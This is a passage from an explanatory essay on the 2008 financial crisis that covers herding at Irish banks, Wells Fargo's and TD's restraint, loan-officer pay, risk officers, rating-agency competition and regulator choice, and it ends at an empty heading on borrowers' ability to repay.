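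Some Irish bankers do seem to have reasoned in this way. Simon Carswell, a journalist who wrote two books about the banks, told Abrahams that Bank of Ireland had a crisis of confidence in around 2004, when its managers wondered what Anglo was doing right that they were doing wrong. The trouble is that they had little reliable information about Anglo. In March 2007 an analyst at Merrill Lynch, which was also Anglo's corporate broker, warned about the bank's exposure to British commercial property. Anglo complained, and Merrill Lynch withdrew the report and published an edited version. (A former colleague of the analyst confirmed this, but thought the original report relied too much on anecdotes.)

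Finally, a bank may copy a rival because the people who object stay quiet or leave. Nyberg's commission found that boards preferred consensus and that directors without banking experience struggled to maintain an opposing view. Some directors registered an objection and then went along with the majority. Over time, other managers replaced those known for being strict about credit. Nyberg saw no sign that the banks had made these changes in order to take more risk, but noted that the changes may have had that effect.

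Better information about Anglo's loans might have stopped a bank that copied Anglo because it overestimated what Anglo knew. A bank that distrusted the loans but feared losing customers would have needed a limit that also applied to its competitors. Charles Prince of Citigroup said he had wanted such a limit for buyout loans.

### How well the findings hold up

Nyberg told Abrahams that he had recognised the essentials of groupthink without testing for it in detail, and that the work was "not strictly speaking a scientific effort". Abrahams tried to test for it at Anglo, using interviews, published accounts and company reports. The psychologist Irving Janis had listed seven conditions that make groupthink likely, such as a leader who does not allow impartial discussion, and eight symptoms, such as pressure on dissenters. Abrahams looked for all fifteen and concluded that the evidence broadly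 supported Nyberg.

He had no access to members of Anglo's main board, so he learned about the board's discussions mostly from staff, competitors and advisers. He also did not look for the same symptoms in banks that came through the crisis well. If their directors were just as deferential, deference would not explain why Anglo failed.

Abrahams's evidence is stronger on whether the other banks copied Anglo, because he interviewed people who worked at those banks or sat on their boards. But they spoke after the crash, when it suited them to say that Anglo and its admirers had left them no choice. Abrahams also defines herding more narrowly than Nyberg does, as following others who seem to have better information. Much of what his interviewees describe is instead fear of losing customers, pressure from investors and wounded pride. Their accounts support the claim that the banks imitated Anglo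 more than they support his explanation of why.

One of the six banks provides a useful comparison. Irish Life and Permanent mainly made home loans and did not compete with Anglo for customers. A director told Abrahams that a new member of its board had nevertheless urged it to be more like Anglo. It did not start lending for speculative property projects, and Nyberg found that it had strict lending rules and routinely told its board about exceptions. Admiration for Anglo was not enough to change this bank's lending, perhaps because it had no customers to lose to Anglo. (It did depend heavily on wholesale funding, so it avoided only one of the other banks' two main mistakes.)

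In *The Role of Decision-Making Biases in Ireland's Banking Crisis*, Lunn (2011) considered seven known biases, including overconfidence and a tendency to give recent events too much weight in predictions. Lunn, an economist at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, treated herding and groupthink as examples of a single bias, the tendency to copy other people's decisions or conform to the majority view. For each bias, he first reviewed experiments and surveys from other countries to see whether it affected similar decisions. He then looked for signs of it in Irish documents and testimony.

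Lunn concluded that the evidence was consistent with all seven biases. He acknowledged that this method makes it easier to show that a bias was present than to measure how strong it was, and that someone looking for examples of a bias may read too much into them. His evidence was mostly about housing, although commercial property caused more of the damage. He also drew on the official inquiries, including Nyberg's, so his paper is not an independent check on them.

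Lunn also describes a reason to doubt that copying is needed to explain the banks' behaviour. In laboratory markets, where experimenters control what traders know and whether they can communicate, prices still bubble and crash. Lunn thinks traders' tendency to expect recent trends to continue is a more plausible cause than infectious excitement. Irish bankers who had never seen a property crash could have made the same mistake separately, which would look much like herding from the outside.

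In December 2014, Nyberg told a parliamentary inquiry that he had reread his report and that his assessment had not changed (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis*, 2014). He described groupthink as thinking the way one's peers do to avoid standing out too much. He thought the Irish boom was unlikely to have ended well even without the American crisis, because the banks had shown few signs of changing course.

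The chairman asked Nyberg what it meant that people had for too long mistaken a solvency crisis for a liquidity crisis. Nyberg explained that a sound bank can run short of cash when lenders become nervous, and that a central bank can then lend to it. Everyone responsible for judging risk in Ireland had told each other, and the government, that the banks were sound. A banker who compared his bank with its competitors would have found nothing to contradict this, because most of them were making similar loans.

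Nyberg testified to the inquiry without his commission's documents, which it had sealed by law when it finished and which he had not seen since. A few people in the banks and public bodies had argued against the prevailing view, some of them persistently. Nyberg said he had hypotheses but "no clear evidence" about why nobody had listened to them.

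## What restraint cost firms and employees

If loose lending and heavy borrowing brought growth, a firm that held back should have lost business, and an employee who turned down loans should have lost pay or influence. Wells Fargo, the second-largest mortgage lender in the United States between 2005 and 2007, is one of the few firms that have put a figure on the loss.

### The business Wells Fargo gave up

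Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs while Countrywide and others made many of them. In its annual report for 2007, Wells Fargo (2008) estimated that it had given up two to four percentage points of mortgage market share between 2004 and 2006 because of this decision and its caution towards borrowers with weaker credit. That was $60 billion to $120 billion of loans in 2006 alone. Other figures in the report imply that the bank made about $292 billion of mortgages that year, so it could have made between a fifth and two fifths more.

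The bank's executives published this estimate in early 2008, when refusing such loans had become something to boast about. *Riders on the storm* (Lashinsky, 2009), by a Fortune journalist, gives some support to the general claim. It reports that Wells Fargo lost significant market share from 2003 to 2007, although its mortgage business kept growing. Restraint made the bank grow more slowly than its competitors.

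Wells Fargo also annoyed the brokers who brought it customers. Its computers flagged people who had applied for a subprime loan but qualified for a cheaper prime one. The bank then offered them the prime loan and sent the broker a copy. Brokers earned higher fees on subprime loans, so they had a reason to take their next customer elsewhere.

Some of the lost market share may have had nothing to do with prudence. Lashinsky (2007), in *Wells Fargo*, recalls shopping in 2004 for a mortgage with a rate fixed for five years, which was not an especially risky loan. Wells Fargo's offer was far from competitive, so he borrowed from a unit of JPMorgan Chase. He assumed at the time that Wells Fargo was simply slow. JPMorgan was pushing hard for this type of loan and came through the first year of the crisis fairly well, so a bank could compete for adjustable-rate mortgages without making the most dangerous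 ones.

Wells Fargo also seems to have overstated how much revenue the industry earned from the loans it had refused to make, which were option ARMs and others with growing balances. Blackwell (2007), an executive in the bank's mortgage division, told a congressional hearing that these loans generated close to 40% of the industry's revenue in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff put option ARMs at 9% of new mortgages that year. The loans were certainly profitable, but for both figures to be right, they would have had to earn almost seven times as much per loan as other mortgages, which is probably too high.

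### Where Wells Fargo loosened its standards

In the same annual report, Wells Fargo admitted it had taken too much risk on home equity loans, which let people borrow against the part of their house's value that they own. It had bought many of these loans from brokers and other lenders. Some were too large relative to the value of the house, and some were made without full proof of the borrower's income. "We should have known better," its executives wrote. The bank put $11.9 billion of the loans, about 3% of all its lending, into a portfolio it planned to run down, and set aside an extra $1.4 billion, mainly for losses on home equity loans.

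Wells Fargo's account faced a more serious challenge in August 2018, when the bank agreed to pay $2.09 billion to settle a government investigation into mortgages it had sold to investors. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government contends that the bank responded to its falling market share by trying to double its output of subprime and Alt-A loans between 2005 and 2006. The bank allegedly encouraged staff to approve more loans outside its guidelines, through a campaign called "Courageous Underwriting", and began paying some credit risk staff partly for growth in market share.

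Much of the new business consisted of stated income loans, a type of "liar's loan". Between August 2005 and October 2007, Wells Fargo compared the stated incomes on 1,211 of these loans with the borrowers' tax records. The two figures differed by over 20% on more than 70% of the loans, and staff could find no plausible explanation for at least 45% of those differences. A risk manager called the results "astounding" and noted that the bank was still expanding the programmes. According to the government, the bank kept many such loans out of its own portfolio and sold at least 73,529 of them to investors. Nearly half of the loans it sold later defaulted.

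Wells Fargo disputed these claims and settled without admitting liability. But a Maryland Attorney General (2020) order states as fact that the bank engaged in the conduct concerning stated income loans. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Pay $2.09 Billion to End U.S. Mortgage Probe* (2018) reports that some competitors had paid larger penalties.

In December 2007, Wells Fargo's chairman, Dick Kovacevich, condemned stated income loans and said that the bank had lost market share by avoiding them, which is hard to reconcile with the allegations. The annual report says only that the bank had rarely offered these loans to borrowers below certain credit scores. That could be true even if the bank offered many to people with good scores, and the two programmes it tested were for prime borrowers.

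Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs but, if the government is right, compromised on another product because it was losing business. After 2004, lenders still bound by state law similarly loosened the terms that the law did not restrict. Refusing to make option ARMs is therefore weak evidence that a bank was cautious in general. Wells Fargo also pressed its branch staff to meet unrealistic sales goals between 2002 and 2016, which led thousands of them to open accounts or sell products without customers' proper consent, according to the FDIC OIG's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020).

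### Toronto-Dominion's exit from structured products

The Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD), one of Canada's largest banks, withdrew from some businesses before the crash. In March 2005 its chief executive, Ed Clark, told investors that the bank withdrew from areas where the rewards did not match the risk (Clark (2005), in *Ed Clark's Presentation*). The following month, GlobalCapital (2005) reported on an internal memo about reducing "less profitable and more complex activities". TD would stop selling structured credit products, which repackage the risk of loans and bonds, to clients outside Canada. It would also close a group that dealt in complex share-based products and stop expanding in Asia.

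The exit cost TD money almost at once. In August, during TD's *Q3 2005 Earnings Conference Call* (2005), Clark reported restructuring charges of C$22 million in one quarter and C$15 million in the next, mostly for severance and offices. TD had lost another C$30 million after tax selling one of the unwanted portfolios, and he warned that more losses could follow. The wholesale bank, which contained these businesses, earned C$90 million that quarter. It would have earned C$130 million without the exit.

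TD could easily afford this. Its Canadian retail and commercial bank made a record C$434 million in the same quarter, and TD raised its dividend. In his letter to shareholders, Clark called the exit a "difficult business decision" and its short-term cost regrettable (TD 2005).

TD left because it no longer liked the balance of risk and reward in these products. Clark did not say that American house prices would fall. The withdrawal was partial, since the memo said TD would keep a global operation that traded structured credit with its own money. Even so, TD recorded losses in 2005 to leave a complex business that other banks were still expanding, and its executives could not have known the decision would later look wise.

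### What made restraint affordable

Both banks had other ways to make money. Wells Fargo earned fees by selling insurance and collecting payments on other lenders' mortgages, and it had cheap deposits from loyal customers. In late 2008 it paid just over 1.5% for its funding, compared with an industry average of 2.1%. A specialist lender such as New Century had no deposits and only one business, so refusing the loans that brokers offered might have left it with little to sell.

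Wells Fargo was also very profitable without option ARMs. In 2006 it earned 19.5% on its equity after tax, almost as much as the median bank in Meiselman and colleagues' sample earned before tax (just under 20%). Its leverage was about 10.5, below the median of 13.4. Judged by return on equity alone, Wells Fargo would have looked like one of the riskier banks. Managers with results like these could lose market share without having to explain poor profits as well.

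Wells Fargo's largest shareholder approved of the bank turning business down. Warren Buffett, whose company held 7.4% of the bank in 2009, told Lashinsky that when his company sought a loan in 2001, other banks offered to lend at only 0.2 percentage points above their own costs, in the hope of winning more profitable work later. Wells Fargo was not interested, and Buffett thought this was exactly the right attitude. Bank of Ireland's owners were less patient, and some sold their shares because its rivals were growing faster.

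Earlier losses may have influenced TD's decision to leave structured products. In the quarter when it reported the cost of leaving, it also set aside C$365 million before tax for lawsuits over Enron, the American energy company that had collapsed in 2001. But past losses do not reliably make banks careful, since many of the banks that suffered most in 1998 suffered again ten years later.

These advantages made restraint possible but did not guarantee it. Citigroup also had a large deposit business and many sources of income, yet its chief executive felt unable to stop making buyout loans. A proper test would compare banks with similar advantages to see which held back. The two banks discussed here cannot provide that test because they were chosen for having held back.

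### Paying loan officers by volume

A bank can also change how much pay its employees lose by being cautious. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a trial at one of the five largest US commercial banks. The bank's small-business loan officers in New England had always received a fixed salary. Other lenders in the area had started paying for performance, and in 2004 the bank's managers decided to try it too.

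From January 2005, about half of the officers received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. The amount they lent counted for half of the bonus formula, and the number of loans and the speed of their decisions counted for a quarter each. Rejecting a doubtful applicant now reduced an officer's pay, which it had not done under a fixed salary.

The bank assigned officers to the scheme according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The assignment was not randomized, but the economists found no significant differences between the groups in 2004. They then compared how the two groups' lending changed, using more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers.

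The officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger, which implies about 50% more lending. The managers had hoped the officers would find new customers, but neither the number nor the quality of applications rose significantly. The officers approved more of the applications they were already getting. They also approved a larger loan than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% in the control group.

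The default rate rose by 24%, although the approved loans looked no worse on paper. The officers had begun to give more weight to credit scores and much less to what they learned about the borrower in other ways, such as interviews. Suppose an applicant has a good credit score but cannot explain how the business will replace a customer it has just lost. An officer on a fixed salary might reject the application, while an officer on the bonus scheme could approve it and point to the score. The scheme included a quality check, but a review of the paperwork might easily miss this kind of problem.

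The bank also became worse at predicting defaults. The economists built a statistical model from observable information about borrowers, and it worked well for loans of the usual size. It stopped working for the unusually large loans that the bonus scheme encouraged, because there was little past data on such loans.

At the start of 2006, the risk-management division told managers that defaults were higher than expected and recommended ending the trial. The managers agreed and returned everyone to a fixed salary, about a year after the bank had begun copying its competitor. It probably helped that the bank kept all these loans, and so bore the losses itself, and that many of the bad ones failed within 12 months. The division also had a control group, which showed that the scheme had caused the extra defaults, rather than the economy. A mortgage lender that sold its loans while house prices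 were rising would have had none of these advantages.

Bonuses do not always have this effect. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a large international bank's bonus scheme, which rewarded volume but penalised poor loan performance. Officers in danger of losing their bonus looked for more new business, but they also monitored their existing borrowers more closely.

### The standing of risk officers

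The risk managers in the New England trial could see the results every month, and their superiors listened to them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether this kind of influence made a difference across the industry. They scored 72 large American bank holding companies on six features of their risk management:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
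- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, better profits and higher share returns. They also had less tail risk, which the study measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method.

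In years without a crisis, banks with stronger risk departments did not earn higher share returns, so investors gave managers little reason to strengthen these departments during the boom. But stronger departments do not seem to have reduced profits. Over the whole period, banks that had them earned more on their assets, though the relationship was strongest in the crisis. This suggests that not every form of caution puts a bank at a disadvantage.

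A cautious bank might choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans, in which case the officer did not make the bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and ran other checks. They think a bank's caution cannot explain the whole result, but acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk departments in later years, and had not strengthened them more than other banks had.

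In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one showed little about a bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Lehman Brothers' chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and the head of its bond business, Michael Gelband, had both warned against taking too much risk. Gelband left in 2007, and Lehman moved Antoncic to a job dealing with government regulators. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the collapse, found in 2010 that Lehman's managers had regularly overruled its risk controls, but he considered this a business judgment and not grounds for a lawsuit.

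The case of HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, is more disputed. The bank dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, in late 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about excessive growth and an out-of-control sales culture. He also said that his successor came from sales and had never managed risk. HBOS denied dismissing him because of the warnings. KPMG, which HBOS hired to investigate, supported the bank but was also its auditor. The largest losses came from corporate lending, which was not the main subject of Moore's work. Still, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the risk department had been weak and lacked standing with the lending divisions.

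Antoncic and Moore lost their positions before anyone could tell whether they were right. Other employees could see this and might reasonably have concluded that objecting would hurt their careers.

### How Wells Fargo came to own option ARMs

Wells Fargo quickly regained market share when the mortgage market declined. In 2008 it was again the country's largest mortgage lender, with 16% of new loans, according to Lashinsky. It had hired successful salespeople from competitors, but its share also rose because competitors disappeared. A lender that makes 10 of every 100 loans, and still makes 10 when the total falls to 60, raises its share from 10% to 17% without making more loans.

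Wells Fargo's largest gain came from buying Wachovia, another big American bank. In 2006, Wachovia had bought Golden West Financial, a California lender that specialised in option ARMs and had popularised them. Losses on those loans crippled Wachovia two years later. At the end of September 2008, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, held a forced auction. Citigroup won by offering $2 billion for Wachovia's banking business, on condition that the government covered part of the losses. Within days, Wells Fargo offered $15.4 billion for the whole company without such a guarantee.

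A bank might pay for a failing competitor if the competitor's branches and depositors are worth more to it than the competitor's shortfall. Suppose the competitor owes $95 billion and owns loans with a face value of $100 billion that will repay only $88 billion, so it is insolvent by $7 billion. If its branches and loyal depositors are worth $15 billion to a buyer, the buyer can pay up to $8 billion and still break even. The buyer also needs enough equity to support the extra loans, and lenders who trust it. A bank that had filled its own books with option ARMs would have had a similar shortfall, so it could not have made the purchase.

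The deal closed on the last day of 2008 for $12.5 billion, after Wells Fargo's share price fell. On the same day, Wells Fargo reduced the recorded value of a $94 billion portfolio of Wachovia's loans by $37 billion, or 39%. The reduction equaled more than three quarters of the equity it had held a year earlier. Wells Fargo had refused to make option ARMs, but it now owned a large number of them, though at a much lower price.

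In the simulated market of leveraged funds, the cautious funds survived the crashes on their own money, but Wells Fargo had help. In October 2008 it took $25 billion from the government's bank rescue programme, and it raised another $12.6 billion from investors. Kovacevich insisted that the bank had not needed the public money and had accepted it under pressure from the Treasury. But after the purchase of Wachovia, the bank's tangible common equity, the part of its capital that investors trust most, was only 2.7% of assets, below the 3% that many of them considered a minimum. By spring 2009 it was still unable to repay the government. Nobody can know how well it would have done if the government had let the other large banks fail.

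The takeover moved the losses to a stronger owner, but borrowers still owed more than their houses were worth, and the crisis had already spread through the banking system. Cautious banks could hardly have stepped in much earlier, because investors valued lenders like Golden West highly during the boom, which made them expensive to buy. Wells Fargo had been losing market share for about five years before it benefited from its restraint in this way.

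Its shareholders had to wait even longer. The shares, which traded above $40 in autumn 2008, briefly fell below $8 in early 2009, and the bank cut its dividend by 85%.

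## Why rating agencies and regulators did not stop it

Investors relied on rating agencies to judge mortgage securities, and the government relied on bank supervisors to keep lenders sound. But the firms that arranged these securities could often choose their rating agency, and American banks could choose their supervisor. A strict agency or supervisor could therefore lose business to a more lenient one, much as a strict lender could.

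### How a strict rating agency lost business

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings. The agencies then began charging issuers instead, at about the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying (Becker and Milbourn, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011). In early 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount they borrowed, so a company issuing $500 million of bonds could pay up to $212,500.

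Issuers paid for ratings because market rules limited many pension funds to investment-grade securities (BBB or better) and let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated ones. Investors wanted accurate ratings, but the issuers who paid the agencies wanted high ones.

Company bonds had some protection against this conflict. Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that companies sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a strict agency's rating by refusing to hire it. The agencies could rate bonds without being hired because listed companies publish their accounts. But to rate a pool of mortgages, an agency needed data that only the arranger had, and the arranger could withhold it from a strict agency and hire another.

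An arranger could save a lot of money by choosing the more lenient of two rating agencies. Suppose it has a $1 billion pool of loans. One agency requires securities worth 20% of the pool to absorb losses before the AAA securities do, and another requires only 15%. By choosing the second, the arranger can sell another $50 million as AAA. If AAA investors accept an interest rate one percentage point lower than investors in the lower-ranked securities, that saves $500,000 a year.

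### What the agencies' staff wrote

The most detailed evidence is in the Levin-Coburn report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in April 2011 with extracts from the rating agencies' internal emails.

In 2004, S&P lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho. The arranger said S&P had required at least 10% more protection against losses than Moody's. An S&P employee wrote that the company could not win the deal back but had to address the problem before the next ones. In another email that year, S&P managers arranged a meeting about changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

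Managers at Moody's thought their competitors were the lenient ones. In 2003, Brian Clarkson, a senior executive there, said Moody's share of ratings for commercial mortgage securities had fallen from 84% to 75% mainly because competitors had eased their standards. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive, later said that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and made everything investment grade. Each agency could therefore see its own concessions as a response to concessions by its competitors.

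Bankers used this rivalry openly. In 2006, a UBS banker heard that S&P was about to introduce a more conservative model and warned that it might force his bank to use only Moody's and Fitch. A senior S&P manager told a colleague that the new model was more conservative, but that S&P had not meant to lose a significant number of deals. In 2005, Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that a new model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share.

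Exceptions also became precedents, as they had at Countrywide and the Irish banks. A Moody's analyst said her group had agreed to some makeshift solutions for one Credit Suisse deal only. When she asked for a better approach on the next deal, the bank said it had not found one and asked Moody's to accept the same solutions again.

Individual analysts had reasons to give in to the banks. Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's, testified that several banks had asked for someone else to review their deals after he examined earlier ones closely, and his superior at the time confirmed this. Yuri Yoshizawa, a Moody's manager, said she took analysts off a bank's deals to protect them from abuse, but she could not recall ever banning the abusive banker instead. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's senior vice president, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that analysts had once feared losing their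 jobs for getting a rating wrong, which was rare. Later they feared being blamed for lost market share, and they knew of colleagues who had been.

Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, one of the last deals before the collapse, shows how the pressure worked. S&P analysts were rating the CDO for UBS in spring 2007, and the UBS banker repeatedly refused to model its payments according to S&P's criteria. A senior S&P director saw no reason to tolerate this and added that such deals were unlikely to perform, but the analysts continued. When one slice failed their test by a hundredth of a percentage point, they searched until they found a mistake that had made the result too harsh, and the slice passed. The mistake may well have been real, but analysts who look for errors only when a deal fails will mostly find the ones that hurt the client. S&P gave eight of the nine slices an investment-grade rating in April.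 Six months later, Moody's, which had issued similar ratings, downgraded all but one to junk, and the CDO was liquidated in 2008.

Investors did not push hard for stricter ratings. In an October 2007 memo, Moody's chief credit officer wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors disliked downgrades of securities they already owned. That same month, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, a manager emailed colleagues to ask whether they should be concerned that the firm's market share had fallen from over 98% of deals to 94%.

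The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations chose these messages from the hundreds of thousands of documents it reviewed. The messages prove that market share influenced particular ratings, but they do not show how often this happened.

### Fitch's entry into company bonds

Becker and Milbourn looked for a more general effect by studying what Moody's and S&P did as a third agency, Fitch, took business from them. Fitch was a small company until a series of mergers between 1997 and 2000. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

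Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's market share rose from 8% to 28% in construction, but only from 30% to 36% in finance. If competition affected ratings, Moody's and S&P's ratings of construction companies should have changed more than their ratings of financial companies.

Becker and Milbourn put ratings on a numerical scale, with one point for each step (from A to A+, for example). When Fitch's market share in an industry was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) higher, the average firm's rating was 0.19 points higher, which is equivalent to raising one firm in five by one step. The effect was smaller when they compared each firm with itself over time, equivalent to raising about one firm in nine by one step, and smaller still for individual bonds, at about one bond in 17.

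Ratings also became less informative. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The link between ratings and the interest that investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $10 million this year by being lenient, with a 20% chance that investors find out and stop trusting it. If its future profits are worth $80 million, leniency costs $16 million on average, so it should stay strict. If a new rival halves those future profits, leniency costs only $8 million on average and becomes worthwhile. Competition can also have the opposite effect, because a customer can punish a bad agency only if there is another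 one to turn to. Earlier research on insurers found that ratings improved when a second agency entered the market.

Fitch's growth had no clear relationship to an industry's borrowing or profits, and the bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from Moody's and S&P. This makes it less likely that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising for some other reason. As a further check, the economists predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share, since it had less room to grow where it was already strong.

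Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed the result. Using the same measure of competition, they found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The effect on company bonds is therefore uncertain. Even if it is real, it is only indirect evidence about mortgage securities, because Fitch was already well established in that market and arrangers had much more freedom to avoid a strict agency.

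### Errors in the rating models

The agencies would have rated many mortgage securities too highly even without competing for clients. Their models estimated future defaults from past ones, and there was little past data on the new loans. Most of the subprime data came from after the mid-1990s, when house prices were rising. A former Moody's manager compared relying on this data to studying a century of weather in Antarctica to forecast the weather in Hawaii. Moody's began using its main mortgage model for subprime loans only in December 2006. Before then, it compared each new subprime pool with pools it had already rated.

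More data did not always help. In 2002, S&P bought records of about 640,000 loans, including many with adjustable rates. Its analysis implied that adjustable-rate loans would default less often than fixed-rate ones. S&P found this implausible and left the result out of its model.

The models for CDOs contained a different mistake, about how likely the underlying securities were to fail together. If each of two securities has a probability p of failing, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then:

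chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a 5% chance of failure for each, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between failures | Chance that both securities fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.85 | 4.3% |

Richard Gugliada, who had run S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P had set this assumption at 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities, and that the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90. If these figures work like the correlations in the formula, S&P's estimate of the chance that two securities would both fail was about half what it should have been. A CDO's top slices lose money only when many of its securities fail, so such an error matters most for the AAA ratings.

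The faulty ratings were partly honest mistakes. Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager who tried to improve its CDO model on nights and weekends, said he didn't think at the time that the ratings were wrong, only that the company was spending too little on getting them right. Moody's bought almost no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, even though its ratings revenue was growing quickly.

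Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, attributed the lack of spending to S&P's market share. He said that S&P already rated 92% or more of mortgage deals, so a better model would not have brought in more revenue. Weak competition, rather than pressure from rivals, may therefore have left S&P with little reason to look for errors. But when a correction would have lowered ratings, as with the new model in 2006, bankers could threaten to take their deals to another agency.

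### How an American bank could choose its supervisor

In 2005, the OCC, the US federal regulator of national banks, also reported that banks had loosened their standards for lending to households overall, for the first time in the 11 years of its annual survey. It linked the change to the banks' efforts to gain market share.

A US bank picks its main supervisor when it picks its charter, the licence under which it operates. Before 2011 it had three options. A national bank answered to the OCC. A state-chartered bank answered to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, the deposit insurer. A savings association, which specialised in home loans, usually answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A bank that disliked its supervisor could apply for a different charter.

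The OCC and the OTS got their money from fees on the institutions they supervised, not from Congress. Larger institutions paid more, so a supervisor that drove away a big bank would have to cut its own budget. Washington Mutual, the largest institution under the OTS, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's income.

Countrywide used this freedom in March 2007, when it converted its bank from a national bank to a savings association. The OTS replaced both the OCC, which had supervised the bank, and the Federal Reserve, which had supervised its parent company. The change had an innocent explanation, since Countrywide mainly made home loans and would now have one federal supervisor instead of two. But it also gave the OTS a very large source of fees when other supervisors were growing more worried about mortgages.

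The move came too late to explain Countrywide's loose lending. New Century was already failing that month, and Countrywide had made its riskiest loans under its previous supervisors. But the possibility that lenders would leave may have influenced those supervisors earlier. For example, the OCC's 2004 exemption of national banks from state lending laws made a national charter more attractive.

Washington Mutual, a $300 billion lender, became the largest bank failure in American history in September 2008. A Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations case study blamed the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), for failed oversight. The OTS agreed to give the bank a failing grade only after it had begun to run out of cash and the FDIC had independently downgraded it. The OTS closed the bank one week later. Investigators thought the earlier grades were too high, and considered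 whether examiners had deferred to the bank's managers or been afraid to downgrade the agency's biggest institution. The fees the bank paid the OTS could have contributed to either problem, but a supervisor can also become too close to a bank that has no plans to switch regulators.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

If weak banks choose lenient supervisors, comparing the supervisors' grades cannot separate the supervisors' leniency from the banks' weakness. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors must by law take turns examining at fixed intervals. The bank does not choose who comes next, and both supervisors apply the same rules. Each examination ends with a grade from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

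Federal supervisors lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors raised it more often. At banks supervised by both a state and the Federal Reserve, for example, the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades. Banks showed more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal supervision, either because they behaved differently or because they reported differently. Agarwal and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that states more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and that banks in those states repaid less of the government's crisis aid.

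The reasons for the leniency are less clear. In the abstract of a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry explained some of the differences between states. In the published version, they found no support for explanations based on self-interest, such as supervisors going easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. They pointed instead to supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to the resources supervisors had. A state official might be lenient because a downgrade could reduce lending in a struggling town.

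In March 2012, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors sent the economists its comments on the draft (CSBS 2012). Some state officials complained that the study was biased because two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve Banks. This is a reasonable concern about how the economists interpreted their results, but bias cannot easily explain why failures were more common in the lenient states.

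The study supports only part of the argument about choice and fees. Supervisors with identical rules can differ greatly in strictness, so a bank can benefit from choosing its supervisor. But the study does not show that supervisors became lenient to keep banks, or compare the OCC with the OTS.

### Capital requirements and stress tests

After the crisis, governments tried to set minimum standards that a bank could not escape by changing its supervisor. The United States abolished the OTS in 2011 and gave most of its work to the OCC. The international agreement Basel III raised the minimum amount of common equity from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, with a further buffer of 2.5% and a surcharge for the largest banks. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed at least $7 billion of common equity to pay dividends without restriction, up from a minimum of $2 billion before the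 change.

A leverage limit that applies to every bank changes how they compete. In the earlier example, the bank with leverage of 30 earned about twice the return on equity of the bank with leverage of 12. If both must stay at 12, they earn the same return, and the riskier bank loses its growth advantage. It can still try to regain that advantage by buying riskier assets that the rules treat as safe, so Basel III also includes a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk weights.

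Stress tests estimate how much equity a bank would have left after a severe recession. In the first big American test, in spring 2009, officials estimated losses at the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Wells Fargo had to raise $13.7 billion, although it had avoided option ARMs before the crisis. The test was useful partly because it estimated losses in a situation that had not yet occurred, whereas the rating models had relied on data from years when house prices were rising. Congress then made these tests a regular requirement.

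### The duty to check that a borrower can repay

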